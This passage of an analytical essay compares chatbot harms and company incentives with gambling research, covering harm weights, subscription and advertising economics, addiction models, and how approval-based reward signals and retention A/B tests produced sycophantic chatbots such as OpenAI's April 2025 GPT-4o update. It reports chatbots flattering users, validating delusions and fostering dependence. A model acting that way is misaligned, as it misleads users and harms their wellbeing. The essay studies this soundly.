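Letting raters answer zero was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because every description of a person's own gambling opened with the words "Your gambling is affecting your quality of life", which strongly implied that zero was wrong. One low-risk description then mentioned only distress, less spending money and reduced savings. Yet the average weight for low-risk gambling was 0.13, about the same as for hearing loss or a moderate anxiety disorder. About a third of the low-risk gamblers surveyed had ticked no harms and counted as zero, so those who had ticked some must have averaged about 0.2. That seems high for people whose most common complaint was having less money for other things.

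But Browne and Rockloff are right that, to overturn the main result, the weights for the other two groups would have to be more than five times too high. Only then would problem gamblers bear as much harm as those groups together. The professionals among the raters gave lower weights than the public, at 0.09, 0.25 and 0.41, but using their weights raises problem gamblers' share of the harm only from 15% to 18%.

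The finding that low-risk gamblers bear half of all the harm is less certain. If their true weight were 0.04, they would bear no more harm than problem gamblers.

Later studies tested whether the mild items are linked to lower wellbeing. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reviews research that used a ten-item version of the checklist. Gamblers who ticked nothing reported the same wellbeing as people who did not gamble. Those who ticked even one item reported lower wellbeing, and it fell further with each additional item. Gambling may not have caused the difference, since unhappy people may gamble more or be quicker to blame gambling for their troubles.

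Other surveys mostly find that harm extends well beyond problem gamblers, but they differ on how much. *Gambling-related harm and the prevention paradox* examined 72 harms separately among 1,524 gamblers. Most of the harms, including severe ones, had more cases in the three lower-risk groups combined than among high-risk gamblers. This tests Rose's observation more directly than the Victorian study does, because it counts cases without using weights. A British survey, *The extent and distribution of gambling-related harms and the prevention paradox*, also found that most people who reported harm were not among the heaviest gamblers in time and money. By contrast, *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which lower-risk gamblers reported almost no harm except to their finances and feelings.

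The objection about substitution applies fully to chatbots. Someone who used to watch television after dinner and now talks to ChatGPT has changed hobbies, and a survey question about "less time for other activities" would count that as harm even though there may be none. A count of mild dependence should exclude that person but include the office worker, who has tried and failed to cut back.

### Where the money comes from

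Gambling revenue is more concentrated than gambling harm. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the British industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. If that is right, the average customer in that group was worth almost 30 times as much to the industry as the average customer outside it. In the Victorian study, the average problem gambler suffered only about 3.4 times as much harm as the average low-risk gambler.

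We can't compare the two figures directly, because they come from different countries and divide gamblers differently. But the contrast arises because a gambling company earns what its customers lose, and one customer can lose an almost unlimited amount of money, while the harm one person can suffer in a year is limited, at least on a scale that stops at death.

A bookmaker who protects the heaviest losers therefore gives up the best customers. By contrast, a chatbot company that charges a flat fee earns no more from someone who talks all night than from someone who asks for a recipe, so it loses little revenue when it steers one person in crisis away from the product. It could lose more by making millions of ordinary subscribers slightly less attached, if some of them then cancel. Chatbot companies may therefore have a stronger incentive than gambling companies to protect the few users at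 risk of severe harm while tolerating mild dependence among the rest, because gambling companies had reason to neglect both groups.

### From problem gamblers to limits for everyone

For years the industry's main response to harm was "responsible gambling". Operators printed helpline numbers, trained staff to recognise distress, and let customers set their own deposit limits or bar themselves from playing. In Rose's terms, this is a high-risk strategy. These measures help some people, but most of them work only once a customer has recognised a problem and decided to act, and they leave the games unchanged for everyone else.

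Britain has since added rules that apply whether or not a customer has a known problem. In April 2019 it cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic roulette machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. In April 2025 it capped stakes in online slot games at £5 a spin, and in May it set a £2 cap for players aged 18 to 24.

Financial checks changed in a similar way. From August 2024, online operators had to look for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits passed £500 in a month. The threshold fell to £150 in February 2025. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, also piloted more detailed assessments for people with much larger losses.

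These British rules apply to everyone and no longer depend on a diagnosis, but they mainly affect people who spend heavily or quickly. Someone who stakes 50p a spin will never notice a £5 cap, and someone who deposits £20 a month will never face a check. The same could happen with chatbots. If a company reminds every user to take a break after three hours, very few will ever see the reminder.

Bookmakers earned less from their machines after the 2019 cut, but the pandemic closed betting shops within a year, so the longer-term effect is hard to isolate. Machine revenue is also a poor measure of harm, because gamblers who leave a machine may keep losing money on their phones.

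A clearer result comes from Norway, where slot machines were once easy to find and popular with young people. In 2006 the country banned the devices that let the machines accept banknotes, which made gambling only slightly less convenient. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports that young people then gambled less often, with declines among light, moderate and heavy gamblers. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and it shows a drop in gambling rather than in harm. The review calls the evidence on gambling sparse but cites much better evidence from alcohol policy, where higher prices and reduced availability cut drinking among moderate and heavy drinkers.

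If chatbots resemble slot machines in this respect, small product changes could affect both the office worker and the person in serious trouble.

### The same sum for chatbots

Nobody has produced disability weights for chatbot use. But Anthropic's study of Claude conversations includes the rates of mild and severe cases, so we can work out how harmful a mild case would have to be, relative to a severe one, for the two groups to do equal harm in total. Anthropic found mild potential to distort a user's beliefs in 1 in 60 conversations, moderate potential in 1 in 245 and severe potential in 1 in 1,300.

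In 1,300 conversations, there would be one severe case, about 5 moderate ones and about 22 mild ones. The 27 lesser cases together outweigh the severe one only if each does, on average, more than 1/27 (3.7%) as much harm. Most of the lesser cases are mild, and a mild case may be no worse than a flattering remark. If a moderate case does a tenth as much harm as a severe one, each mild case must still do, on average, a little over 2% as much harm as the severe one for the lesser cases to outweigh it.

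The other ratings in the study give different thresholds:

| Rating | Lesser cases per severe case | Harm needed per lesser case, relative to a severe one |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 27 | 3.7% |
| Distorted value judgements | 40 | 2.5% |
| Distorted actions | 181 | 0.6% |
| Attachment | about 10 | about 10% |
| Reliance | about 22 | about 4.5% |

Reliance is the rating closest to mild dependence. For this rating, a user who habitually checks the chatbot would need to suffer about a twentieth as much as one who cannot get through the day without it. That is quite possible, but the study does not measure it.

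These thresholds assume that chatbots are equally responsible for harm at every level. If they aren't, the answer can reverse. Take distorted beliefs again, and suppose that an average lesser case involves 5% as much harm as a severe one:

| Share of severe harm caused by the chatbot | Share of lesser harm caused by the chatbot | Harm needed per lesser case | Which total is larger, if lesser cases are 5% as bad? |
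|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.7% | Lesser |
| 10% | 50% | 0.7% | Lesser |
| 50% | 25% | 7.4% | Severe |
| 50% | 10% | 18.5% | Severe |

On the 5% assumption, the severe cases outweigh the lesser ones if the chatbot's share of the lesser harm is below about three-quarters of its share of the severe harm. If it is below 1/27 of that share, the lesser cases could outweigh the severe ones only if each lesser case were worse than a severe one, which is absurd.

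Chatbots may cause only a small share of the harm in both severe and mild cases. Sharma and colleagues describe users who already suspected that someone was following them and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude made matters worse by agreeing, but some of these people might have reached the same conclusion alone. In a mild case, a person who hears from a chatbot that a poor business idea is brilliant may not believe it, or may have friends who would have said the same.

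A randomised trial avoids some of this guesswork because it isolates the harm that the conversations caused. A published effect size from the French trial of daily personal conversations would be more useful for this calculation than any number of transcripts.

Counting transcripts also gives a number of conversations, while the formula uses a number of people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The same rates imply about 2 million less severe ones. Nobody knows how many people those 2 million would involve, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

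The gambling weights are a poor way to fill the gap because they cover a year of someone's life, while a conversation may last five minutes. They also leave out deaths, which are the main reason anyone worries about severe incidents. In Victoria a low-risk gambler suffered about 30% as much as a problem gambler. If that ratio did apply to Claude conversations, the lesser ones would outweigh the severe ones eight to one.

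We can count deaths and mild dependence together by measuring both in healthy years lost. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are mildly dependent on it, and that each of these 12 million people loses 1% of a year's wellbeing every year. In the Victorian study's terms, each would give up about five weeks of the next ten years to be free of the habit. Together they would lose 120,000 healthy years every year. A death at 16 takes away roughly 65 years of life, so this mild dependence would do as much harm as about 1,850 such deaths a year.

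Those assumptions are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each person loses 0.1% of a year's wellbeing instead of 1%, the equivalent falls to about 185 deaths. If ChatGPT causes only a tenth of that smaller loss, it falls to about 18. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots cause each year either, so mild harm could plausibly add up to more than severe harm or to less. The gambling research is a reason not to assume that mild harm is negligible in total, but it doesn't provide the missing numbers for chatbots.

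A company may not have to choose between preventing severe cases and reducing mild ones. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe distortions of belief mostly intensified as the conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation from the chatbot. Less flattery for everyone might therefore prevent some crises too, whereas a tool that intervenes only at the severe stage would leave most of the 27 lesser cases unchanged.

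## How chatbot companies earn money and what a returning user is worth

How much a company loses by making its chatbot less absorbing depends on how its customers pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, business contracts, and usage fees from software developers. An office worker who talks to a chatbot for an hour each night is worth more to the company under some of these arrangements than others.

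### Flat subscriptions

A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however much they use the product, up to a limit. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic paid plan and $100 or $200 for plans with larger allowances, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Every reply uses computing power, so someone who asks for one recipe a day costs far less to serve than someone who talks for hours.

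Anthropic's prices for developers allow a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose the chatbot answers 40 messages from the office worker in an hour, and each reply is 300 words long. That is about 400 *tokens*, the words or parts of words that models process. Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, costs developers $10 per million tokens of output, so the replies would cost 16 cents. The model also has to process the conversation so far before each reply. At $2 per million tokens of input, this would cost another 70 cents, though Anthropic discounts text the model has already processed.

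Thirty such evenings would therefore cost a developer between $5 and $26, while the office worker pays $20. Anthropic's own costs are presumably below its list prices, so it probably still makes money on the office worker, but much less than on the person who wants recipes.

Companies control this cost by capping use. In November 2026 OpenAI fixed a billing mistake that had undercounted how much people used its newest models. It told subscribers they would reach their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Customers who reach a limit may have to buy credits or a more expensive plan, so very heavy use can bring in more money even from subscribers.

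Below the cap, a flat-fee company wants customers to return and keep paying, but doesn't necessarily want long sessions. Its most profitable customer uses the chatbot briefly and never cancels. People tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use, though, so the company still benefits when customers make the chatbot a daily habit.

### What a subscriber is worth

Companies often estimate a subscriber's value from monthly margin (what the subscriber pays minus the cost of serving them) and churn (the share of subscribers who leave each month).

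Suppose the margin is $10 and churn is 5%. The company earns $10 in the first month. There is a 95% chance that the subscriber is still there to bring in $10 in the second month, a 90.25% chance in the third, and so on. The expected total is:

10 + 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.95² + … = 10 ÷ 0.05 = $200

So a subscriber's value is the monthly margin divided by monthly churn. If churn falls to 4%, the value rises to $10 ÷ 0.04 = $250. In this illustrative example, a fall of one percentage point makes each subscriber worth a quarter more, which is why companies care so much about churn.

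The same calculation shows when a flat-fee company would accept longer sessions. If a new feature cut churn from 5% to 4% but also made people talk more, the company would still gain as long as the extra computing cost less than $2 a month per subscriber. At exactly $2, the margin would fall to $8, and a subscriber would again be worth $200 ($8 ÷ 0.04).

The formula assumes that margin and churn never change, although new subscribers often leave faster than established ones. It also counts a dollar earned in two years as equal to a dollar today. If the company discounts future income by 1% a month, the two values fall to about $168 and $202, so the lower churn is worth $34 instead of $50.

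Even a tiny change in churn matters to a large company. In the imaginary A/B test, a chatbot stopped asking questions late in the evening. If that raised monthly churn from 5% to 5.1%, each subscriber would be worth about $4 less, and a company with 100 million subscribers would lose almost $400 million over the lifetime of their subscriptions. A product manager could argue for keeping the questions on that basis alone, without knowing that anyone wanted to use the chatbot less.

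Like retention figures, this calculation does not distinguish satisfied subscribers from those who can't break the habit. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) describes retention in consumer AI businesses as "behavioral rather than contractual". Most consumers can cancel in any month, so the company depends on them to keep wanting the product, or at least to keep using it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

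OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 to people on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan. By the end of August, the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and had tens of thousands of advertisers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports. These rates scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so a figure taken just after a shopping peak may be too high.

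Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), so advertising brought in roughly 4% to 6%. That is only $2 to $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not subscribe. A subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, about as much as adverts shown to a hundred free users. For now, OpenAI has more to gain from persuading a free user to subscribe than from keeping that person chatting and seeing adverts.

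That could change if advertising keeps growing, which is not assured. In August, several advertising agencies said publicly that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT adverts, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

Google has so far put adverts in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries and introduced adverts on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Its main chatbot, the Gemini app, has more than 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In December, Google was hiring an engineering director to bring adverts to that app too. It plans to choose them using several messages from a conversation, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

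Adverts on follow-up questions give a company a reason to prefer longer conversations, because each question is another chance to show one. But some conversations are worth much more to advertisers than others. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An office worker describing a dull meeting is a less promising customer. But if the company can use several messages to choose adverts, a mention of back pain or a holiday might make that conversation valuable too.

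Anthropic does not sell advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign of an advertising plan in the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### Metered use and business contracts

Under metered pricing, customers pay for what they use. Developers who build products on Claude pay by the token, and consumers may pay for extra credits. Some companion apps charge for individual messages or features. Each additional use is profitable if its price exceeds the computing cost.

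Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use, which brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Much of the metered income comes from businesses. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September and together supplied 74% of revenue. They paid about $2.2 million each on average. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at about $230 each, so the average large customer was worth more than 9,000 small ones.

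A business contract may combine a subscription with metered charges. Claude's self-service plan for large organisations starts at $20 a month for each employee, plus charges for usage. Employers spend less than $75 a month on Claude, on average, for each employee who doesn't write code (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

OpenAI is also selling more to businesses, and those sales more than doubled between July and late September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Its total revenue is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 through a provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. This is why OpenAI's annualized revenue appeared as $70 billion in September and $50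 billion in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

The effect of extra use on profit depends on the type of payment:

| How the customer pays | Effect of an extra hour of use on profit | Most profitable customer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, below the cap | Falls by the cost of computing | Keeps paying and uses little |
| Advertising | Rises if adverts earn more than the computing costs | Often asks about things to buy |
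| Per message, token or feature | Rises by the price minus the cost of computing | Uses a lot |
| Business contract with a fixed fee | Falls by the cost of computing | An employer that renews for all its staff |
| Business contract with metered use | Rises by the price minus the cost of computing | An employer that hands over more work |

The table leaves out how today's use affects customers' later decisions. An extra hour of use that costs a flat-fee company 20 cents may still be worth it to the company if it makes the customer less likely to cancel.

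### Why a market may supply too much of a habit

This does not show that companies will sell people more of a habit than is good for them. If users foresee the consequences of a habit and can act on their own judgement, a company earns more by giving them what they want. Economists disagree about how far these conditions hold for habits.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made the case that they can in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, past use builds up a stock that slowly fades. In a simplified form, with *S* as the stock, *c* as current use and *d* as the share of the stock that fades in each period:

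next period's *S* = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *c*

A larger stock of past use makes a person want to use the product more today and, if the habit is harmful, also makes them worse off. Becker and Murphy assume that people know this and choose the pattern of use that is best for them over their whole lives. A person may therefore accept future harm because the enjoyment is worth it, and will use less today if they expect the price to rise next year.

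In this model, people take a habit's harm to themselves into account when they develop it. Competition helps them by lowering prices and improving the product, and the market does not supply too much unless the habit also harms other people. The office worker's behavior is hard to explain with this model, though, because someone who planned this consistently would not keep resolving to stop and then failing.

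Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi changed one assumption in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). They kept the stock of past use but gave people a self-control problem called *present bias*, which is putting extra weight on whatever happens now. Suppose an evening with the chatbot gives the office worker 10 units of enjoyment but takes away 12 units the next day through tiredness and a neglected hobby. The office worker gives everything after today only 70% of its full weight.

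- The day before, both the enjoyment and the cost are in the future. The office worker compares 7 with 8.4 and plans to skip the conversation.
- When the evening comes, the enjoyment is immediate. The office worker compares 10 with 8.4 and starts talking.

The office worker ends up 2 units worse off, and will make and break the same plan again the next night. Economists call the part of the cost the person failed to count, 3.6 units here, an *internality*. It is like the cost a polluter imposes on neighbours, except that it falls on the person's own future self.

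Gruber and Kőszegi tested whether smokers look ahead by studying American states that had passed a rise in cigarette tax but not yet introduced it. People smoked less before the tax took effect, as Becker and Murphy would predict from their rational model. But people with present bias also look ahead, so the result fits both models. Gruber and Kőszegi preferred their own model, which includes present bias, because smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for ways to make themselves quit. They calculated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a packet higher than under the rational model.

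Competition has a mixed effect if people have present bias. Users who know they have it might choose a chatbot that lets them set a closing time, so a company could win customers by offering that feature. Users who expect to cut back tomorrow see no need for a closing time, and companies will mostly compete for them by making the habit cheaper and more enjoyable.

Flat pricing gives the company less reason to lengthen a session than metered pricing does, but it makes the user's self-control problem worse in one respect, because another hour is free. Cancelling the subscription would solve the problem, but it takes effort now for a benefit later, and people with present bias tend to put off such tasks.

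Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim reach a more pessimistic conclusion about competition in *Addictive Platforms* (2023). In their model, platforms earn money from users' attention and choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is worse to join overall, but each additional minute on it is more attractive to someone who has joined. The model's users have no self-control problem. They decide which platforms to join, then divide their limited attention among them.

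Ichihashi and Kim find that when attention is scarce, adding competitors can leave users worse off. Each platform makes its service more addictive to draw users' time away from the others, which a platform without rivals has less need to do. Limiting people's use may make platforms less addictive, and so can being able to charge for the service.

Their model applies best to a free chatbot that depends on adverts. If OpenAI and Google both came to rely on advertising, competition between them could make ChatGPT and Gemini more habit-forming. Adverts currently provide only a small part of OpenAI's income, although most of its users are on the free plan. Unlike the platforms in the model, chatbots need significant computing for each minute of conversation, so a minute gained from a rival is worthwhile only if it eventually earns more than it costs.

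### Reasons for companies to hold back

Computing costs are the most direct restraint on long sessions. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Landymore, so it has good reason to avoid conversations that cost money and bring in no revenue. Anthropic's computing costs, including the cost of developing new models, equaled 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. But this restraint will weaken as computing becomes cheaper, and it hardly applies to short daily visits.

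Financial trouble can also push a company to keep users coming back. OpenAI's revenue barely grew in October and November 2026, and it needs to keep its subscribers. The company had already set a target for daily users in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

Business customers give companies a different reason for restraint. An employer wants a contract checked correctly, and loses money if a chatbot praises a bad one. Anthropic's prospectus presents Claude's written rules on safety and honesty as a reason businesses choose it. Large customers can move their work elsewhere. Sacra reports that many already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift tasks between them. A scandal over manipulative design could therefore cost a company far more than the consumer subscriptions involved.

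This protection does not necessarily cover ordinary users, because a company can make its consumer chatbot warmer than the version it sells to employers. Still, Anthropic has less to gain from mild dependence than OpenAI, because Anthropic has no adverts and earns only about a fifth of its revenue from subscriptions. If the claim about incentives is correct, Anthropic will do more than OpenAI to reduce mild dependence, all else being equal.

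Trust matters to consumers as well. After OpenAI began testing adverts, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of them. Anthropic evidently thought some people would choose a chatbot for that reason. Users who feel manipulated can leave, and under the churn formula even a small rise in departures is expensive.

But people can't leave because of manipulation they don't notice, and users' ratings of Claude's replies suggest that they often don't notice it. *Optimising for Flourishing* describes a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which people who talked to a more sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with seeing others in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot.

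## How retention measures shape what a chatbot says

A chatbot company trains a model, tries several versions on its users and releases one of them. Users' reactions influence each of these stages, so a way of talking that brings people back can end up in the product even though nobody at the company wrote the replies or chose that style.

### How a click becomes part of training

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering questions. Developers then train it to imitate good answers. After that they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies to many prompts, each reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

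The scores combine several *reward signals*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like them.

Users show what they like with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or by choosing between two replies that ChatGPT sometimes shows side by side. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposted a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT offered such choices millions of times a day. OpenAI's staff called training on the results "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People can't score every practice reply by hand, so developers often train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores.

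Much then depends on how heavily approval counts. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and training scores two possible replies out of 10 for quality and for likely approval:

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total if quality counts for 80% | Total if quality counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

With these invented scores, the flattering answer gets the higher total when quality counts for less than about 57% of it, so the model can learn to flatter without being told to.

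GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, owed much of its popularity to LUPO, according to the Journal. Early versions that relied heavily on users' choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, where people compare two models without knowing which is which. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The LM Arena results don't prove that users were rewarding flattery, since a model can be more helpful with tasks such as writing an awkward email without being better at science.

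### How a company picks the version it releases

OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and safety on candidate versions of a model. Experienced staff also talk to them, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The company then A/B tests promising candidates on a small share of users and compares the users' ratings, their choices between replies and how they use the product.

For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important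 measure.

Choosing a chatbot by its return rate can favour dependence even if everyone involved wants to help users. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot, A and B, with 1,000 people each. On a typical day, 400 people come back to A and 420 to B. Ten of the extra 20 come back because B gives better answers. The other ten had meant to do something else that evening, but they come back because B ended their last conversation with a tempting question. The company sees only that B has 20 more returning users, so it releases B.

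If the company picks the version people come back to most at every update, its chatbot may become steadily harder to leave. Even if that was the managers' only criterion, whether they tolerated the harm depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

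### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI engineers made many candidates for an update to GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

HH did worse in the vibe check. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

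Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's written rules prohibited ChatGPT from flattering people, but the company did not require a model to pass a sycophancy test before release. Its managers therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good results on everything the company did measure. They released HH, and OpenAI later wrote that they did so because of positive signals from the users who had tried it.

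The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. Many complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one person got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the business-plan example, that would be a move from the 80% column toward the 50% column.

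In its first public statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Anthropic found that users gave above-average approval to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that the problem with such feedback isn't limited to OpenAI.

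The rollback is evidence against a simple version of the claim about incentives. OpenAI had a model that brought more people back, and withdrew it within days, before any family had sued. But the model's flattery was unusually visible, and users were publicly mocking it.

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So the company removed the flattery that had embarrassed it and left a less obvious kind in place for hundreds of millions of people. This fits the claim about incentives, but it also fits an ordinary trade-off between a model's manner and its abilities.

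We also do not know how much of HH's advantage came from flattery, because an A/B test compares whole versions. People may have come back to HH because it remembered more about them or knew about recent events. OpenAI has not said how large the advantage was. In its brief, Georgetown Law also asks who approved the release and how the update scored on the company's internal safety measures.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, a higher return rate alone should no longer get a flattering model released.

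After OpenAI's trial with MIT, some of the company's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

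The colleagues had a point, since the trial could not show that long sessions caused the worse outcomes. But OpenAI could have tested a break reminder with little effort. It apparently revived the idea only because of severe cases, so the reminders it introduced in August 2025 are weaker evidence of concern about mild dependence than they appear.

### Whether people prefer chatbots that flatter them

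OpenAI's test of HH is unpublished, but academic experiments have examined the same preference. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o that sided with them. They became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality than the other half did, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

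These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale, so they don't mean that 13% more people would come back. People's average stated likelihood of returning differed by about 0.6 points. The researchers asked about intentions and did not observe whether anyone returned.

The comparison chatbot was also harsh. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they told it to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have been avoiding a scolding more than seeking flattery.

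*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by adding a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

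Those who picked the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who picked another to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that chose among the three by popularity would still have released the flattering one. But feeling understood is a real benefit, and a lonely person may reasonably value it more than advice.

The same researchers ran the three-week trial in which people with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 with the neutral chatbot. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, so a company that protected only its most vulnerable users would miss most of those affected. However, the difference is small, and the researchers chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as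 ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also scheduled the conversations, so the trial could not measure how often people would return on their own.

It is also unclear whether flattery makes people rely on a chatbot more over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people in a three-week study asked a chatbot to settle subjective questions about their lives. These questions became significantly more common among users of a sycophantic chatbot, but not among users of a balanced or challenging one. But the three trends did not differ significantly when compared directly.

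The wording of a question can change which reply people prefer. In another test in *LLMs as Oracles*, participants asked for their immediate preference favoured a model's original replies over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not by a clear majority. Training on answers to the self-discovery question would reward different behaviour, and a thumbs-up button is much closer to asking for an immediate preference.

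### Chai's experiments with engagement

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published experiments that measured whether users actually came back. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) openly aimed to make the company's chatbots more engaging. The models were primitive by today's standards, but the method is easy to follow.

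The researchers had records of millions of replies and what users did next. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Whenever someone sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, the best systems of this kind made conversations up to 70% longer.

They then compared three goals for the reward model in a test lasting 30 days. One version predicted whether the conversation would continue. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the last predicted both together. The table gives the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

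| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that users would accept improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept them talking, though it barely lengthened conversations. A company can therefore stop trying to lengthen sessions and still become very good at bringing users back.

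The result also suggests that retention responds to many improvements unrelated to dependence. People who got fewer unsatisfactory replies may have returned because the product was better. Even one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that engaging conversations were good for users and did not report how many returning users had meant to stop.

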